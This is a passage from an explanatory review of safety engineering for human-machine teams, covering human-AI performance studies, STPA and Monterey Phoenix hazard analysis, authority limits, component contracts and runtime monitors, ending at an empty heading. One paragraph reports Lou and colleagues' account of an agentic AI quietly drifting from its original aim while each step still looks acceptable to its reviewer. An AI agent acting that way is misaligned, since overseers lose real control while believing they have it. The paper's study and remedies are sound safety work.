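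Medical data show a similar pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven studies and found that people and AI together outperformed either alone in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the people, who corrected too few of its errors. People can also misjudge how much an AI's answer adds to their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement.

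The average hides large differences between tasks and years. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the combinations lost performance in decision tasks but gained it when creating content, and that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied the feedback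 experimentally, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result.

A much larger update supports the original average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) and underperformed the better of the two (g = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. However, the comparison with the better partner requires a measurement of the AI alone, which was available for only 171 of the results. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second model from another family audited the work, but they acknowledge that the two models could make similar errors.

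These findings are a reason to test any claim that adding a person makes an AI system more accurate. They are weaker evidence on whether mixed teams do worse than human teams, because the meta-analyses do not compare mixed teams with pairs of people. Two people may also do worse together than the better of them would alone.

### The dispute over calling machines teammates

Cooke argues that designers of machines should take the idea of a team seriously. Members of effective teams divide roles among themselves, back each other up, share knowledge of their goals and communicate because they depend on one another. Each of these habits suggests something a machine should be able to do. Her experiments are good evidence for this view. On mission scores alone, the synthetic pilot seemed an adequate replacement for a novice. The researchers found its weakness because they also used measures they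 had developed for human crews. Cooke nevertheless advises against simply copying human roles when designing machines.

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that words such as "trust" and "team" lose part of their meaning when engineers apply them to machines. A person who relies on a teammate can be hurt, blamed or disappointed, whereas a machine has nothing to lose. The paper also describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants told to treat an autonomous agent as a teammate sent it more messages about the task than those told to use it as a tool. But participants acknowledged messages and commented on performance only when their partner was human.

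Lou and colleagues take a position between the two. They keep the three levels of situation awareness but question the assumption that people and machines will understand each other better the longer they work together. They are concerned about agentic AI systems, which plan and act over many steps and may revise their plans and priorities. For example, an agent organising a conference might gradually start to favour low cost over easy access. Each booking looks reasonable to the person who reviews it, so the person and the agent appear to agree, although the agent is no longer pursuing the original aim. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling".

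As a remedy, the paper suggests that an agent should need new approval before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to another system. It also warns that responsibility becomes unclear, because a bad result may come from the person's instructions, the agent's objectives or a later update. The paper is a theoretical commentary and does not test how often these problems occur.

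*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises similar language, arguing that "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without establishing that the person can change its decisions. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may benefit legally from giving a person a nominal role. The paper also cites the 2024 meta-analysis and infers that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That inference goes too far, because in the calculation above the combination of person and AI becomes more accurate as the AI improves, even while it falls further behind the AI alone.

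Wilson and colleagues' main argument applies equally to the word "teammate". A report that "the team" made a decision leaves out who had the information, time and authority to stop it. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

The two sides mostly address different problems. Teamwork research helps engineers decide what a machine should communicate and when, but it cannot determine who should be held responsible for the result. For example, calling the Uber car and its operator a team must not obscure Uber's part in the crash.

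## Finding unwanted interactions during design

At Überlingen, the collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller each gave an instruction that could have worked, but the aircraft collided because the instructions conflicted. Engineers want to find such conflicts during design, when they can remove them by changing a rule. Many of their usual methods are poorly suited to this because they start from a component failure.

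### Why a search for broken parts misses interactions

Two traditional methods of hazard analysis are the failure-mode table and the fault tree. In a failure-mode table, engineers list every part of a system, each way it can fail and what would happen next. For a delivery robot, the rows might include a stalled motor, a failed camera and a flat battery. In a fault tree, engineers put the accident at the top and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it, until they reach basic events with known probabilities. If a lift falls only when its cable and its brake both fail, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that the lift falls is one in 100 million.

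Neither a failure-mode table nor a fault tree would help an engineer discover that two robots can get stuck yielding to each other in a hospital corridor. Every row of the table describes a fault, and neither robot has one. A fault tree with "medicine not delivered" at the top would branch down to faults in the same motors, cameras and batteries. An engineer could add a branch for two robots reaching the narrow stretch together, but only after thinking of the problem. Multiplying the probabilities of the robots' actions would then give a misleading result, because the actions are not independent and each robot is certain to back out once both have advanced.

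Hazard analysis methods reflect the machines they were designed for. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that traditional hazard analysis developed around isolated component failures. Components such as valves and sensors still fail, so engineers need the older methods as well.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it to look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has failed. In the *STPA Handbook*, she bases the method on a wider account of how accidents happen. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) likens it to a fault tree analysis that covers more scenarios, including some with no failure.

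Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, worked through an example for NASA in which an autonomous system takes over the job of lowering an airliner's landing gear. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot who is not flying usually does this job, after checking the state of the aircraft and the clearance to land.

The analysis starts from the losses people want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. One hazard is that the landing gear is not down before touchdown. If nobody notices, the aircraft may crash or catch fire. If the pilot notices, the pilot can abandon the landing and try again, which takes extra time and money. One hazard can therefore lead to several losses, and the analysts record each link.

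Next they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who commands what and what information comes back. Alves and colleagues drew separate lines for the pilot and the machine even where both can give the same command. The pilot presses a button and learns new procedures in training, while the machine sends a message over a network and receives new procedures as data. Drawing the lines separately exposed the danger that the pilot and the machine may hold different information and handle the same flight differently, even if both communication routes work.

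The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows them for the machine's control of the gear. The first entry comes from the NASA example, and the others are illustrations.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The machine does not lower the gear before touchdown |
| Given when dangerous | The machine raises the gear while the aircraft is on the runway |
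| Too early, too late or out of order | The machine lowers the gear while the aircraft is flying too fast for it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The machine stops lowering the gear before it locks |

A full entry also states the context that makes the command dangerous, since lowering the gear is right at one speed and harmful at another.

Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could have seemed reasonable at the time. Many scenarios involve the controller's process model, its internal picture of whatever it controls. In the example, the machine leaves the gear up because it has learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, such as particular sensor readings. The analysts trace this to a failed sensor, and then to poor testing and training that never covered sensor failures. This chain does include a fault, but an analysis that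 stopped at the sensor would have missed the gap in the machine's training.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example that involves no fault. Software proposes plans for a fleet of drones, and a human operator approves them. The unsafe command is an approval that comes after the plan has stopped serving the mission. This happens because the software updates its proposals so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. If a review takes 40 seconds and a new plan arrives every 30, each plan is replaced before the operator finishes reviewing it, even if the plans are good and the reviews are careful.

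### Commands that are dangerous only together

Basic STPA examines one controller's command at a time, and it covers what another controller is doing only if the analyst thinks to include it. Alves and colleagues saw this as a weakness for aircraft in which both the pilot and the machine make decisions. For example, a pilot who suspects a faulty sensor may move the landing gear by hand while the machine, relying on that sensor, commands the opposite. Alves and colleagues want the machine to question the pilot in that case, but to take over if the pilot is incapacitated. They found that STPA gave little guidance on analysing such conflicts.

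Kopeikin and colleagues extended the method to teams of controllers. They define nine ways in which controllers collaborate, such as sharing authority over a process, transferring it from one to another, coordinating as equals, or joining and leaving the team during the work. Analysts then look for unsafe combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give two commands, and each command is either given or not, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations. Another eight cases cover timing, such as one controller starting a command before the other has finished. Three controllers with four commands each have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 combinations, so Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm to manage the growing number of combinations.

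Überlingen illustrates what the extension adds. Each order to descend could have worked if the other aircraft had not descended too. An analyst who considered each command separately could find a safe context for each and stop there. A list of combinations includes the case where both aircraft descend, so the analyst has to ask when that could happen. The list also includes the case where nobody acts, which for the landing gear would mean that the pilot and the machine each leave the job to the other.

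Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the extended method, STPA-Teaming, to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system may find something new, and the inventor of a method is likely to apply it with unusual care.

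Engineers may need such methods most where they have the least experience. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service combined more kinds of collaboration than those already in use. They caution that their sample does not represent all systems.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied a different extension, STPA-Coordination, to a Norwegian course for drone operators. The trainees managed up to three drones and took turns directing the mission and handling the aircraft. They sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, particularly when switching roles. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, and they were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise.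 Stensrud and colleagues proposed showing more clearly who has authority and filtering the alerts.

Many of these problems had already appeared during the course and prompted the analysis. The analysis therefore shows that the method can help organise known problems and turn them into design changes, which is easier than predicting problems before they appear.

### Generating every sequence

STPA gives an analyst a list of prompts, whereas Monterey Phoenix, a modelling language and tool from the US Naval Postgraduate School, generates the possible sequences of events automatically. An engineer describes what each actor, including people and the environment, can do by itself. The two basic relations between events are order (one event comes before another) and inclusion (a larger event contains smaller ones). The engineer states the interactions between actors separately, as constraints. For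 example, a receiver cannot read a message until the sender has sent it. The software then lists every sequence that the constraints allow.

Many behaviours can repeat indefinitely, so the engineer sets a limit, called the scope, on how often each loop may run. With a scope of three, a drone might detect at most three objects. Limiting the loops relies on the small scope hypothesis that most flaws in a model also appear in small examples.

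*Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017) includes a case that involves only people. A bystander may give a rescue drug to someone who has overdosed, and a first responder who arrives later may give it too. In the simplest form of the model, each of them either gives the drug or doesn't, so there are four combinations. In one combination, both people act sensibly, but the responder gives a second dose without knowing about the first. The suggested remedy was a wristband on which the bystander records the dose and the time.

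Adding the wristband to the model as a constraint would remove the unwanted sequence from the model, but on the street the wristband works only if the bystander has one and uses it. Likewise, the constraints in the small model from *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems* (Giammarco, 2018) cut 224 scenarios to six at a scope of three, but only within the model. Giammarco recommends leaving the interactions loose at first, looking at every scenario that appears, and only then adding constraints. Some of the removed scenarios will be impossible anyway, such as a reply that comes before the question. Others may be possible and unwanted, and the real system needs something to prevent each of those.

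In Giammarco's later study of a search-and-rescue game, a loosely constrained model produced two sequences that broke the game's rules in three unexpected ways. The corrected model produced eight sequences, all valid.

### Surprises in drone missions

Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, used Monterey Phoenix to model a swarm of drones searching for people in distress. When a drone had just enough fuel left to get home, it flew home or landed. Revill noticed that in some of the generated sequences, a drone found a possible survivor and then immediately left. The search rule and the fuel rule each worked, but together they could cause a drone to abandon a person the mission was meant to save.

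Revill proposed two alternatives. In one, the operator can tell the drone to keep tracking until it runs out of fuel, because a life is worth more than a drone. In the other, the nearest drone takes over before the first one leaves. The fuel threshold then has to allow for the replacement's travel time, which changes constantly as the drones move.

Giammarco's 2017 account describes the opposite case, also from Revill's work. A drone that has reached its fuel limit finds a new target and starts tracking it, so it may crash. Giammarco lists three possible requirements: the drone could report the target's last known location and go home, ask the operator for permission to stay, or track only targets it had found before reaching the limit. The software can reveal the conflict between the fuel limit and the search, but people have to decide which takes priority.

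Putting the failures into one model also exposed an inconsistency between safety measures that nobody had noticed. Revill had planned the response to each failure separately, and two of the responses sent the drone back to its launch point. When a drone had left its permitted area, the routine first deleted its stored waypoints in case they were wrong, but it did not do this when a drone had lost contact with its camera or other payload.

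*Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems* (Philips, 2024) describes a model of two underwater drones that survey neighbouring areas of the seabed and then meet to exchange information. After pruning, the model had 4,617 possible outcomes. In one, the first drone hits an undetected object and stops working. The second finishes its area, goes to the meeting point and receives no message. It concludes that the first survey is incomplete, goes to finish it and hits the same object.

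The meeting point was a recent addition, and the US Navy programme had chosen to prioritise completing the survey if one drone did not report. Finishing a teammate's work is usually helpful, but here it sends the second drone along the path where the first has just been destroyed in a collision. Modelling one drone alone would not have revealed the problem. Philips suggests offsetting the second drone's path to make another collision less likely.

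### Tracing a failure through two decision loops

The drone models have rather simple human operators. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* concentrates on the points where a person and a machine exchange information as each runs its own decision loop. The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
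2. Mark each point where an action by one affects the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list has two parts, which the paper calls lenses. One covers the person, who may use the machine as intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The other covers the machine's output, including its accuracy, its bias and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output.

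The worked example is set at a fictional airport where an AI system recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft with a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier while the controller had a heavy workload. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI system each work out where to fit it in, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

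The controller may be unable to understand the recommendation in time. Tracing this failure forward gives an immediate effect, lost time, which cancels the benefit of having the machine. If the failure keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore recommendations, including good ones, or to accept them without understanding them. Tracing it backward gives two possible causes. The data may be at the edge of what the machine can handle, or the recommended order may keep changing in response to small changes in the data.

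Constant changes can defeat a careful controller, as they defeated the operator reviewing the drone plans. One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A light that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker when the value hovers around 50%. If it turns green only above 55% and red only below 45%, small fluctuations around 50% won't change its colour. As in a line of cars, a stage that damps changes can protect the stages after it, and several unstable stages in a row can make the instability worse.

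The paper recommends telling the controller when the machine is near the limits of its operational design domain, although this can be hard to detect. It also suggests monitoring controllers for unusual patterns in the recommendations they accept. The method resembles a failure-mode table for the exchanges between person and machine. Its main advance is that the analyst traces how each failure affects the other partner's behaviour. However, the paper gives no fixed procedure for this tracing, and its example does not describe a real air traffic control system.

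### How the methods compare

In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, Kaloudi and Li judged four methods on seven factors that contribute to emergent risks. Their example was a drone swarm that receives false sensor data. One method extends STPA to cover security as well, and another does the same for the failure-mode table. The third is a Bayesian network, which calculates how evidence about one event changes the probability of others. The fourth is a framework that combines event and fault trees with an analysis of uncertainty. The table summarises their verdicts on five of the factors.

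| Factor | STPA | Failure-mode table | Bayesian network | Event and fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complex interactions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reinforcing feedback | Yes | Limited | Limited | No |
| Change over time | Yes | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Information that only some parts have | No | No | Yes | Yes |

STPA did best on the factors closest to undesired emergent behaviour, such as feedback and interactions. It did not provide probabilities or cover parts whose workings are hidden, such as neural networks. None of the four methods fully dealt with deliberate attacks. Kaloudi and Li concluded that the methods could complement each other and that a new framework might be needed.

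Kaloudi and Li based these judgements on earlier literature. They did not apply the four methods to one design and count the problems each exposed. Some of the judgements are also disputable. For example, they say Bayesian networks have little ability to handle dependencies between components, although representing dependencies is the purpose of such a network. A fairer criticism is that the network contains only the dependencies its designer has included.

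The comparison does not include Monterey Phoenix or the team version of STPA, but the corridor robots give an idea of how they differ. With basic STPA, an analyst who thought to include the other robot in the context could find that giving way is unhelpful if that robot is also giving way. The team version lists all four combinations of the robots' choices, including the two in which they make the same choice, but treats them as separate moments. Monterey Phoenix can join these moments into a sequence, so an engineer can see the robots advance, back out and advance again. At a scope of three, the sequence would stop after three rounds, and the engineer would have to realise that it could go on for ever.

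### What analysts can still miss

All of these methods depend on what someone decides to include. At a military exercise in 2010, a small drone was tracking a target when a sea hawk attacked and disabled it. Revill points out that Monterey Phoenix could produce this event only if the model included wildlife as an actor that can interact with the others. Including a general "environment" might prompt someone to think of birds. The software generates every combination of the behaviours an engineer has written down, but many more combinations could occur.

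STPA depends on the analysts' skill and knowledge, and Alves and colleagues doubted it would be enough by itself for a new kind of system with no history of use. A real control structure may have hundreds of components, so analysing it by hand is slow and error-prone. They recommend automating parts of the work, adding simulation, and writing down what each controller assumes about the others. For example, if the pilot assumes the machine will announce every gear command, an analyst can check whether it does.

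Small limits can also exclude long sequences. If a drone has enough spare fuel for three detours and crashes on the fourth, a model with a scope of three will never produce the crash. There is some evidence that such cases are uncommon. Revill describes an earlier test by Giammarco, using a different tool, in which raising the limit from three to 20 exposed no new behaviours. But this was a single model, and some problems in traffic and supply chains take many repetitions to build up. A model made of events would also miss a ripple that grows by 3% from one car to the next, unless an engineer added the cars' speeds.

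Raising the limit soon produces more sequences than anybody can read. If a drone has three options each time it goes round a loop, and can go round up to three times, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible sequences. Two such drones have 1,600 combinations, or about 1.2 million if each can go round up to six times. A computer can search these for a particular pattern, such as tracking a target after reaching the fuel limit, but an engineer has to know the pattern to search for it.

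It is also uncertain whether these methods prevent accidents. The examples show that analysts can use them to find plausible problems, but those problems might never have occurred, and prevented accidents leave no record. Philips reports a review of 847 papers on model-based systems engineering, the wider practice of designing systems with formal models. Of these papers, 360 mentioned its potential benefits and only two gave a measured result.

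For the underwater drones, Philips reports that building the models took four weeks and $30,000, and finding the problem took another week and $6,000. Each mission had an estimated 0.7% chance of a catastrophic collision and, if one happened, a 50% chance that the second drone would pass close enough to hit the same object. If replacing the second drone costs $1.5 million, second collisions lose an average of about $5,250 a mission, and preventing them would recover the $36,000 in seven missions. This is a reasonable case for spending five weeks on a model, although it assumes that the estimated collision rates are right and that the remedy works every time.

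## Requirements and architectures that limit unwanted interactions

After engineers find an unwanted interaction, they still have to prevent it. For the two underwater drones, they would have to write a requirement, such as never following the path on which a teammate fell silent, and build something that enforces it. Some requirements specify what people must be able to learn from a machine and make it do. Others limit how one part of a system can affect the rest. Engineers enforce these limits through the system's architecture, which is how they divide it into parts and connect them.

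### Observable, predictable and directable machines

A machine is observable if the people working with it can find out what it is doing, predictable if they can tell what it will do next, and directable if they can change what it does while it is working. Each property is of little use without the others. The operator of the Uber test car could take the wheel at any moment, so the car was directable, but its alert came too late to help her.

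Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, argue that designers must build these properties in from the start, because a better display cannot add them later. For example, if a robot recalculates its whole route every second, no display can reliably show where it will be in a minute. They also describe an experiment with students and a block-moving game, in which more autonomy sometimes made the machine harder to understand and led to more coordination breakdowns.

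A tester can check the requirement "the robot shall report every change of mode within one second", but not one as vague as "the robot shall be observable". *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 explicit requirements for teams of people and robots into six categories, such as sharing information, dividing control and reducing risk. The researchers started with 72 documents and found usable requirements in 14. The categories then fitted 412 of 448 requirements from another set of documents. An engineer can use the categories to look for gaps in a specification, but they do not show whether a team that meets all the requirements works better.

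### A copilot that follows crew rules

Airlines train pilots to coordinate using a practice called crew resource management. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) turns two rules from this practice into requirements for a software copilot in an air taxi. Under the first, a crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement. Under the second, the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision.

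In one of their scenarios, tall buildings disturb the satellite navigation. The aircraft also has a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, which tracks the aircraft's motion. The copilot treats a sensor as unreliable if its position estimate is too far from those of both other sensors. It must then tell the pilot, recommend another sensor and wait for an answer. If the pilot disagrees, the copilot must not switch sensors.

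Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked this design in two stages. They first modelled the pilot and the copilot as components, and proved that the team would have nine desired properties if each component met its requirements. They then translated the copilot's program into a form a model checker could explore, and used 50 queries to test whether the program behaved as intended. Together with simulated flights, this work exposed nine errors.

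| Location of the error | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's program | 5 | It did not check that the replacement sensor was reliable |
| Translation for the model checker | 2 | A wrong number type made false properties appear proven |
| Copilot's requirements | 1 | Brackets were in the wrong place in the rule for recommending a sensor |
| Requirements on the pilot | 1 | The pilot's choice of landing site came one time step too late |

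Two of the program's other errors were failures to respond to the pilot's decisions. A test of how well the copilot flew might not have revealed them.

The copilot also repeated commands because the first one took effect only after a delay. The researchers fixed this by storing each command until it had taken effect. Players in the beer game made much the same mistake when they reordered beer that was already on its way.

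The proof has a gap because the team developed the program and the formal model in parallel, and the two did not match exactly. For some requirements, the researchers could check only the closest equivalent in the program. The sensor rule also has a weakness that no proof of the program would remove. If two sensors give the same wrong reading, the copilot rejects the correct reading from the third.

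### Who has the last word

Designers who have no formal model can use rules of thumb. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen, grouped under noticing events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating. Several define observability and predictability more exactly. For instance, a display should show the machine's current mode, its goals in that mode and the conditions that will make it change mode. Such a display could have shown the driver who steered around a pothole that the steering function was off.

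Another rule, from Jalaeian and colleagues, is that the display should put the machine's interpretation beside other information about the world, so that a person can spot errors the machine cannot detect. For example, mud on a car's sensors may cause its software to register obstacles on a clear road.

They also advise designers to intervene as gently as the situation allows. Their scale runs from displaying nothing to highlighting, recommending, interrupting the person's work, and finally taking control. A misleading recommendation does more harm when the machine makes it more forcefully.

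The fourteen rules came from a review of 120 articles, and 21 practitioners tried them on real designs in two rounds. This process can make rules clearer and easier to apply, but Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the rules work in practice.

Their most contentious rule is that machines should defer to people, who must be able to take full control. They cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, in which software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues add that pilots need control because they often have to handle failures that no procedure covers. Of the major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe, 55% involved an equipment malfunction, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist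 or procedure covered the malfunction. These figures leave out incidents that pilots made worse.

Alves and colleagues describe a pilot who has a seizure and kicks the rudder hard to one side. An automated copilot that always defers to the pilot would let the aircraft crash, but one that can lock the pilot out might do so when its own software is at fault. They conclude that no design can both protect the aircraft from its crew and let the crew override every failure of the machine. Somebody has to decide in advance who has final authority in each situation. Regulators did this after the Überlingen collision, when they told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with the air traffic controller.

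Even a person with full authority to intervene needs enough time to do so. Neogi and colleagues point out that if the software that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails, it is unclear what a pilot could do.

### Bounded authority

Unclear authority causes two problems in a team. In what Alves and colleagues call an authority gap, nobody acts when someone was supposed to, perhaps because a mode change went unnoticed. In an overlap, two members try to control the same thing. Software that keeps an aircraft within its safe limits has sometimes overridden the crew and caused an incident or prevented a recovery.

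A hierarchy can reduce both problems. In the 4D/RCS architecture, which US government researchers developed for unmanned vehicles, each decision-making unit, or node, has exactly one superior. When engineers apply the architecture to a mixed team, a person leads it from the top. Below the leader come the interface, a manager that shares out the work, a manager for each task, and finally the machines and people that carry the tasks out. Each node has a list of actions that it may take without asking its superior, and it may take no others. It reaches a decision in five steps:

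1. It updates its model of the world from sensors and reports.
2. It predicts the result of each option.
3. It ranks the options by the goals its superior has set.
4. It checks whether it has the authority for the best option and, if not, tries the next.
5. If it has no permitted option, it goes into a safe state and informs its superior.

A robot that cares for an elderly person might be authorised to fetch and offer medicine, but never to force the person to take it. If the person refused, the robot would refer the matter upwards. Engineers can also mark certain actions as critical, so that a node must refer them to the human leader before taking them.

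This arrangement can limit a component that learns. The component's suggestion enters at the second step as one more option, and the fourth step blocks any action outside the node's authority, whatever the component has learned.

Limits on individual nodes do not necessarily protect the resources those nodes share. Suppose ten robots may each draw up to 5 kilowatts from a charging circuit that can supply 40. If all ten draw their maximum at once, they demand 50 kilowatts and trip the circuit, although each has stayed within its limit. A higher-level node therefore has to keep the total within 40 kilowatts by dividing that capacity among the robots. Letting the robots trade charging slots directly would be faster, but the higher-level node's record of which robot is using which slot would then be out of date.

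Referring decisions upwards also creates work. If each of the ten robots refers three decisions an hour and each decision takes two minutes, the person at the top is busy the whole hour. A few extra referrals then produce a queue, like the one that formed when San Francisco's traffic lights went out. Designers can shorten the queue by giving the robots more authority, but this leaves more decisions unchecked.

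### Contracts between components

A contract between components states what each one needs from the others (its assumptions) and what it will do in return (its guarantees). A battery's contract might guarantee an hour of power, assuming that the temperature stays above freezing and the motors draw no more than 2 kilowatts. The motors' contract must then guarantee that they stay within that limit. If every assumption matches a guarantee from another component or a known fact about the surroundings, engineers can prove properties of the whole system without examining the inside of each component.

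Contracts can become circular, as when one robot guarantees to move if the other waits, and the other guarantees to wait if the first moves. Engineers avoid this by making each guarantee depend only on what happened at earlier moments. The contracts then always hold if they hold at the start and if their holding up to one moment ensures that they hold at the next. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' model, for example, the pilot answers an alert one time step after the copilot gives it.

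The proof assumes that the pilot always answers the copilot, but real pilots may be too busy to do so. The copilot changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, so if the pilot doesn't answer, the aircraft keeps navigating by the faulty sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had proved that this could happen only if the pilot had disagreed, the fault was new, or no reliable sensor had been available. The proof is still correct under its assumption, but it doesn't cover a pilot who fails to answer. The researchers left this case to future work.

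An assumption can also hide a problem by oversimplifying the model. When the team removed its assumptions about how the aircraft and its sensors behave, the model checker produced new cases. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, but only because the model lacked the relevant physics. In another, faulty sensors returned to normal before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. That could happen in a real city, where satellite reception may recover as soon as an aircraft clears a building.

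People's behaviour is especially hard to put into a contract. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities for a rescue robot that finds an injured person and can either ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional. The software looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that meet a safety target often enough.

Suppose the person needs help within four minutes in at least 80% of cases. Help arrives after two minutes if a survivor agrees to give it, and after six if the survivor refuses and a professional has to come. If the robot's software predicts that 85% of survivors will agree, asking them appears to meet the target. If only 60% actually agree, help arrives in time in only 60% of cases. Lestingi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions, and they include a component that retrains the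 predictor when its accuracy falls.

Contracts also help a team keep track of its assumptions. Neogi and colleagues report that in later work on the copilot, engineers used a shared set of contracts to catch conflicts as they changed the roles of pilot and machine. But another group in the same NASA programme found that a proof, like a hazard analysis, covers only the scenarios that somebody included.

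### A stopping rule

Engineers may be unable to prove much about a complex controller, such as one that has learned to drive from examples. In runtime assurance, they let the controller run the system but add a simple, trusted monitor that switches to a safe fallback before the system crosses a limit. In a warehouse vehicle, for example, the monitor might trigger braking to a stop before the vehicle hits an obstacle.

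The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose the vehicle travels at speed v, its brakes slow it by a, and t seconds pass before they start to work. It covers a distance of vt during the delay. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The monitor must therefore brake when the gap falls to:

v²/(2a) + vt

With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the rule gives these distances:

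| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Gap at which to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |

To show that the vehicle will not hit a stationary obstacle, engineers have to verify only the monitor, its sensors, the switch and the brakes. They can change the complex controller without repeating that work.

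The rule is itself a contract with assumptions. If a wet floor limits braking to 3 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs nearly 22 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

The rule also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If two vehicles drive towards each other at 10 m/s and both brake when the gap is 15 metres, the gap shrinks by 10 metres during the delay. Each vehicle then has 2.5 metres left to brake, and they collide while each is still moving at 8.7 m/s, although both monitors worked and both sets of brakes met their specification. The vehicles need to brake when the gap equals the sum of their stopping distances, which is 30 metres.

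### Safe vehicles that make no progress

Suppose the engineers correct the rule and add a margin of 2 metres. The same two vehicles now meet in a single-lane tunnel, brake at 32 metres and stop 2 metres apart. Neither can go forward without breaking the rule, and the rule does not require either to reverse. The vehicles are safe but may stay there indefinitely. This is a deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for the other, whereas the robots in the hospital corridor kept moving back and forth.

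Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A vehicle can satisfy many safety properties by standing still, so two vehicles that are each safe can form a system that meets those properties but makes no progress. If they stop in a tunnel and block it, the blockage may become dangerous when an ambulance needs to get through.

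A monitor cannot establish that vehicles have violated a requirement to get through the tunnel eventually, because however long they have waited, they might still get through later. Engineers can replace this requirement with a deadline, such as leaving the tunnel within 60 seconds of reaching it. A monitor can check whether the vehicles meet the deadline and refer the problem to a superior node if they don't.

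Preventing the deadlock requires a rule that covers both vehicles. A superior node could reserve the tunnel for one vehicle at a time. With two tunnels, though, two vehicles might each hold one tunnel while waiting for the other. A standard remedy is to number the tunnels and make every vehicle reserve them in numerical order. A vehicle that holds tunnel 2 then never waits for tunnel 1, so the vehicles cannot block each other in this way. This can leave a tunnel empty while the vehicle that reserved it is still on its way.

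### What a monitor should watch

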